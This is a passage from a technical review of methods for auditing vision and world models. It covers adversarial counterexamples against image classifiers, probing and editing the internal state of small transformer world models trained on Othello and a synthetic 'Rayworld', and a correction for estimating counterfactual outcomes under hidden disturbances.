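Gradient-based attacks clearly lowered accuracy more than small rotations did, but wide Halton sampling lowered it more than any of the attacks. Jain and colleagues say that Halton sampling needed five times as many trials to find an effective counterexample, which is hard to reconcile with the 27.4% accuracy under that sampling unless they kept only some of the trials. The results for individual classes are more informative. VGG-16 missed every bus under all three attacks, but finding that weakness didn't require a clever search, since random rotations of up to 17° already cut its accuracy on buses from 96.9% to 4.0%.

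Thirty participants still named the objects correctly 98% of the time, so the changes had not changed the correct labels. The counterexamples also lowered the accuracy of another network, ResNet-50, to between 58.8% and 71.6%. After retraining on counterexamples, VGG-16 scored 79.7% to 91.8% against new attacks aimed at the retrained versions, compared with 48.3% to 68.5% for the original.

A separate demonstration used 3D-SDN, which de-renders images, to change the positions, angles and colours of cars in driving scenes until a detector missed a grey car directly ahead. The driving images were synthetic, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the method works on photographs.

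A counterexample alone doesn't identify the cue the model relies on, because the search changes several parameters at once. The auditor can restore them one at a time to see which one brings back the right answer. Comparing the sizes of the changes is less useful because a rotation and a change of colour have no common unit.

### Reading and setting the state of a world model

A simulator keeps its state in named variables that a user can change. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested whether a model trained only to predict observations can be used in the same way. They trained the same transformer, with about 25 million parameters, separately on variants of two simple worlds.

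In the board game Othello, the model receives the moves of randomly played games and predicts the next move. It never receives the board, on which tokens change colour when the opponent encloses them. In Rayworld, which the researchers invented, two discs move at constant velocity across a flat area. An observer sees them through 128 rays, so each moment produces a single row of 128 pixels. The model predicts the next row. The only clues to a disc's distance are how many rays it covers and which disc hides the other.

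To test whether the state was readable, Brodjian and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict the simulator's variables from the transformer's internal features. A probe scores 1 if it makes no errors and 0 if it does no better than a guess that ignores the features.

They then tested whether they could set the state. After 20 steps, they changed one thing in the simulator, by flipping a token or moving a disc, and tried to make the same change inside the model in three ways:

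- Direct steering makes the smallest change to the features that moves a linear probe's output to the new state.
- Gradient steering adjusts the features in 100 small steps until a nonlinear probe gives the new state.
- An inverse map, trained on ordinary pairs of simulator states and features, predicts the features from the new state and overwrites the old ones at one layer.

The simulator also supplied the correct next observation after each change. Let $e_1$ be the distance from the model's new prediction to that observation, and $e_0$ its distance to what would have followed without the change, counting only the pixels or board cells where the two differ. The score, called the Edit Index, is

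$$\frac{e_0 - e_1}{e_0 + e_1}$$

The score is +1 if the prediction fully reflects the change and −1 if the change had no effect on the prediction. The researchers counted a score of +0.4 or more as a success only if the error over the whole output also fell by at least a quarter.

| World | Linear probe score | Direct steering | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, normal rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
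| Othello, simpler placement | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, simpler placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, discs vanish at times | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

The probes recovered the state in every row, but that did not predict whether an intervention could set it. In Rayworld, direct steering could move the linear probe's output exactly to the disc's new position without the predicted picture showing the disc there, so checking the edit with the same probe would have wrongly counted it as a success.

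In Othello without flipping, an extreme case, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a token's colour depends only on its cell. A probe can therefore read the colour perfectly, even from an untrained network. But the model never needs colour as a separate variable, and no method could change it. In Rayworld, too, much of what a probe could read came from the input. A nonlinear probe scored 0.945 on an untrained network and 0.973 on the trained one.

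### Why the inverse map worked

The layers where edits succeeded suggest that the two models work differently. With normal Othello rules, the inverse map worked only after the fourth and fifth of the eight blocks of layers. Preventing the last two blocks from attending to earlier moves hardly worsened predictions. The model seems to build a representation of the board halfway through and compute the legal moves from it.

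The Rayworld model has no such bottleneck. When Brodjian and colleagues passed its intermediate features straight to the output layer, a rough version of the next picture appeared after the third block and most of it after the fifth. They suggest that the model shifts recent pictures along and refines the result, without computing the discs' two-dimensional positions. If so, the inverse map would succeed by writing a partly finished picture rather than by setting a stored position.

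The map does more than reproduce training examples. Averaging the features of the ten most similar training states gave an Edit Index of only +0.33 with 128 rays, compared with +0.59 for the map. Yet the map explained only about a third of the variance in the features it replaced. Much of that variance therefore probably has little effect on the next prediction.

Brodjian and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible prediction may contain less information than the simulator's state. They propose calling a model's use of such a summary a shortcut. This definition is broader than one limited to cues that fail when the training correlations break, since their models predict almost perfectly on new examples from the same world.

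They also tested a remedy that follows from their explanation. They rendered each Rayworld picture from a different viewpoint and gave the model that viewpoint only after its internal state was fixed, so the state had to work for every possible viewpoint. With eight rays, the Edit Index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for direct steering and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. The gain disappeared when the final rendering step had access to the whole history, as expected from their explanation. With 128 rays, the gain was smaller.

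These are small models of very simple worlds, they all share one architecture, and the main test covers a single step. A change to a disc's position mostly vanished one step later, because the transformer drew again on the earlier pictures, which still showed the disc on its old path. A change lasted only when the researchers rewrote that history too.

Even so, the results give auditors strong reason for caution, because a driving model may not use the distance to the next car even if a probe can read it from the model's features. The auditor should run the same kind of probe on an untrained copy, then change the feature and check the model's predictions or steering instead of the probe's output. Ding's attempt to turn the camera inside an image generator failed this kind of test. But a failed edit doesn't prove that the model ignores distance, because the edit may have used the wrong direction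 in the features. Changing the distance in a simulator and rendering new input avoids this problem, although it shows only that the model responds to the change, not how it represents distance.

### Hidden disturbances

Setting a variable is not enough to answer every "what if" question about a world model's predictions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers a boat that heads east and is pushed off course by an unseen current. Where would it have ended up had it headed north in the same current? Training data contain only one outcome of each event, in this case what happened after the boat headed east.

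The paper proves that such data can't settle the counterfactual question, however much there is and however large the model. Suppose one action leads to an outcome $U$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one world, the other action would also have led to $U$, and in a second world it would have led to $1-U$. Each action produces the same spread of outcomes in both worlds, so observed transitions can't be used to tell them apart. But if the first action led to 0.9, the other action would have led to 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. A generative model that infers the hidden noise and reuses it has the same problem, because training doesn't determine which noise under one action corresponds to which noise under another.

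An auditor who built the scene doesn't face this, since the simulator can replay the same current. Without a simulator, the paper's solution is to assume something about physics. If $s$ is the state before the action, $a$ the action actually taken, $o$ the observed outcome, and $m(s,a)$ the model's prediction, the estimate for another action $a'$ is

$$\hat o' = m(s,a') + \big[\,o - m(s,a)\,\big]$$

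The bracket holds the part of the outcome that the model did not predict. Suppose the model predicts that the boat moves 10 metres in whichever direction it heads. The boat headed east and ended up 10 metres east and 3 metres south of where it started. The current caused the 3-metre drift south, so heading north should have taken the boat 7 metres north. The method needs only two predictions and the observed outcome, with no retraining.

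The correction is exact if the current shifts the boat by the same amount whatever its heading. Usually there is some interaction, because a different heading takes the boat into slightly different water. For smooth forces, this builds up slowly. The share of the disturbance's variance left unexplained shrinks with the square of the duration, so halving a short enough step cuts it to about a quarter. No other method with the same information can improve on that rate for all systems of this kind. The paper lists what the correction needs, with examples:

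| Assumption | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions depended only on what the model observes, plus independent chance | An autopilot that uses the same camera | A skipper who feels the current and steers against it |
| The records cover the action in question | Random use of the whole rudder range | An autopilot that never turned hard |
| The disturbance adds a force of its own | A current or a gust of wind | A worn motor that delivers a fraction of each command |
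| Nothing collides or reaches a limit | An arm moving freely | A ball hitting a wall |
| The step is short enough | Control many times a second | A long prediction |
| The model's input determines how the system responds | Frames that show position and speed | A hidden object |
| Effects add up in the chosen measurements | Positions | Raw pixels |

### Tests on rendered simulators

The main tests covered a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm, a container of liquid and an underwater vehicle. Each world model predicted the features that an existing image encoder, such as DINOv2, would produce for the next frame. The simulators could replay an event with the same disturbance but a different action. These replays supplied the true counterfactuals for scoring, but not for training.

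On the first four simulators, the uncorrected models explained 38% to 46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes, while the corrected models explained 86% to 96%. An ideal predictor with a perfect model of the simulator but no information about which disturbance had occurred explained only about 50%. When the researchers swapped in outcomes from events with other disturbances, the corrected models' scores fell to 6% or below, so the gain came from the observed event. Scores for the underwater vehicle reached 90% to 94%, but only with sixteen times as much training data.

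These figures are for the correction applied to physical quantities such as joint angles. A separate readout extracts these quantities from the features, which requires labelled frames. Applying the correction directly to the features needs no labels and still gave 73% to 94% on the first four. The researchers set the disturbances to account for about half the variance, which left a lot of room for improvement, and they used no real-world recordings.

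The method also failed where the theory predicts it should. When the fault in the robot hand scaled each command instead of adding to it, the corrected predictions of joint angles were worse than always guessing the average. In a task where a pusher may or may not touch a block, the correction failed for the block's speed even with perfect average predictions. On raw pixels, the correction left a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving the boat.

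Ordinary records can sometimes show that the interaction is too large, for example when outcomes vary more after stronger commands, but they can never confirm that it is small. Confirming that requires knowing how the disturbance enters, repeating trials under the same disturbance, or using a simulator in which an auditor can replay both actions and measure the interaction directly.

The proof also affects how auditors should score world models. If a simulator run includes a hidden gust of wind, even a perfect model can only predict the average over possible gusts, so scoring its prediction against that one run will count the difference as an error. A fairer counterfactual test would first give the model the outcome of one action, then ask it to predict the outcome of another action in the same gust.
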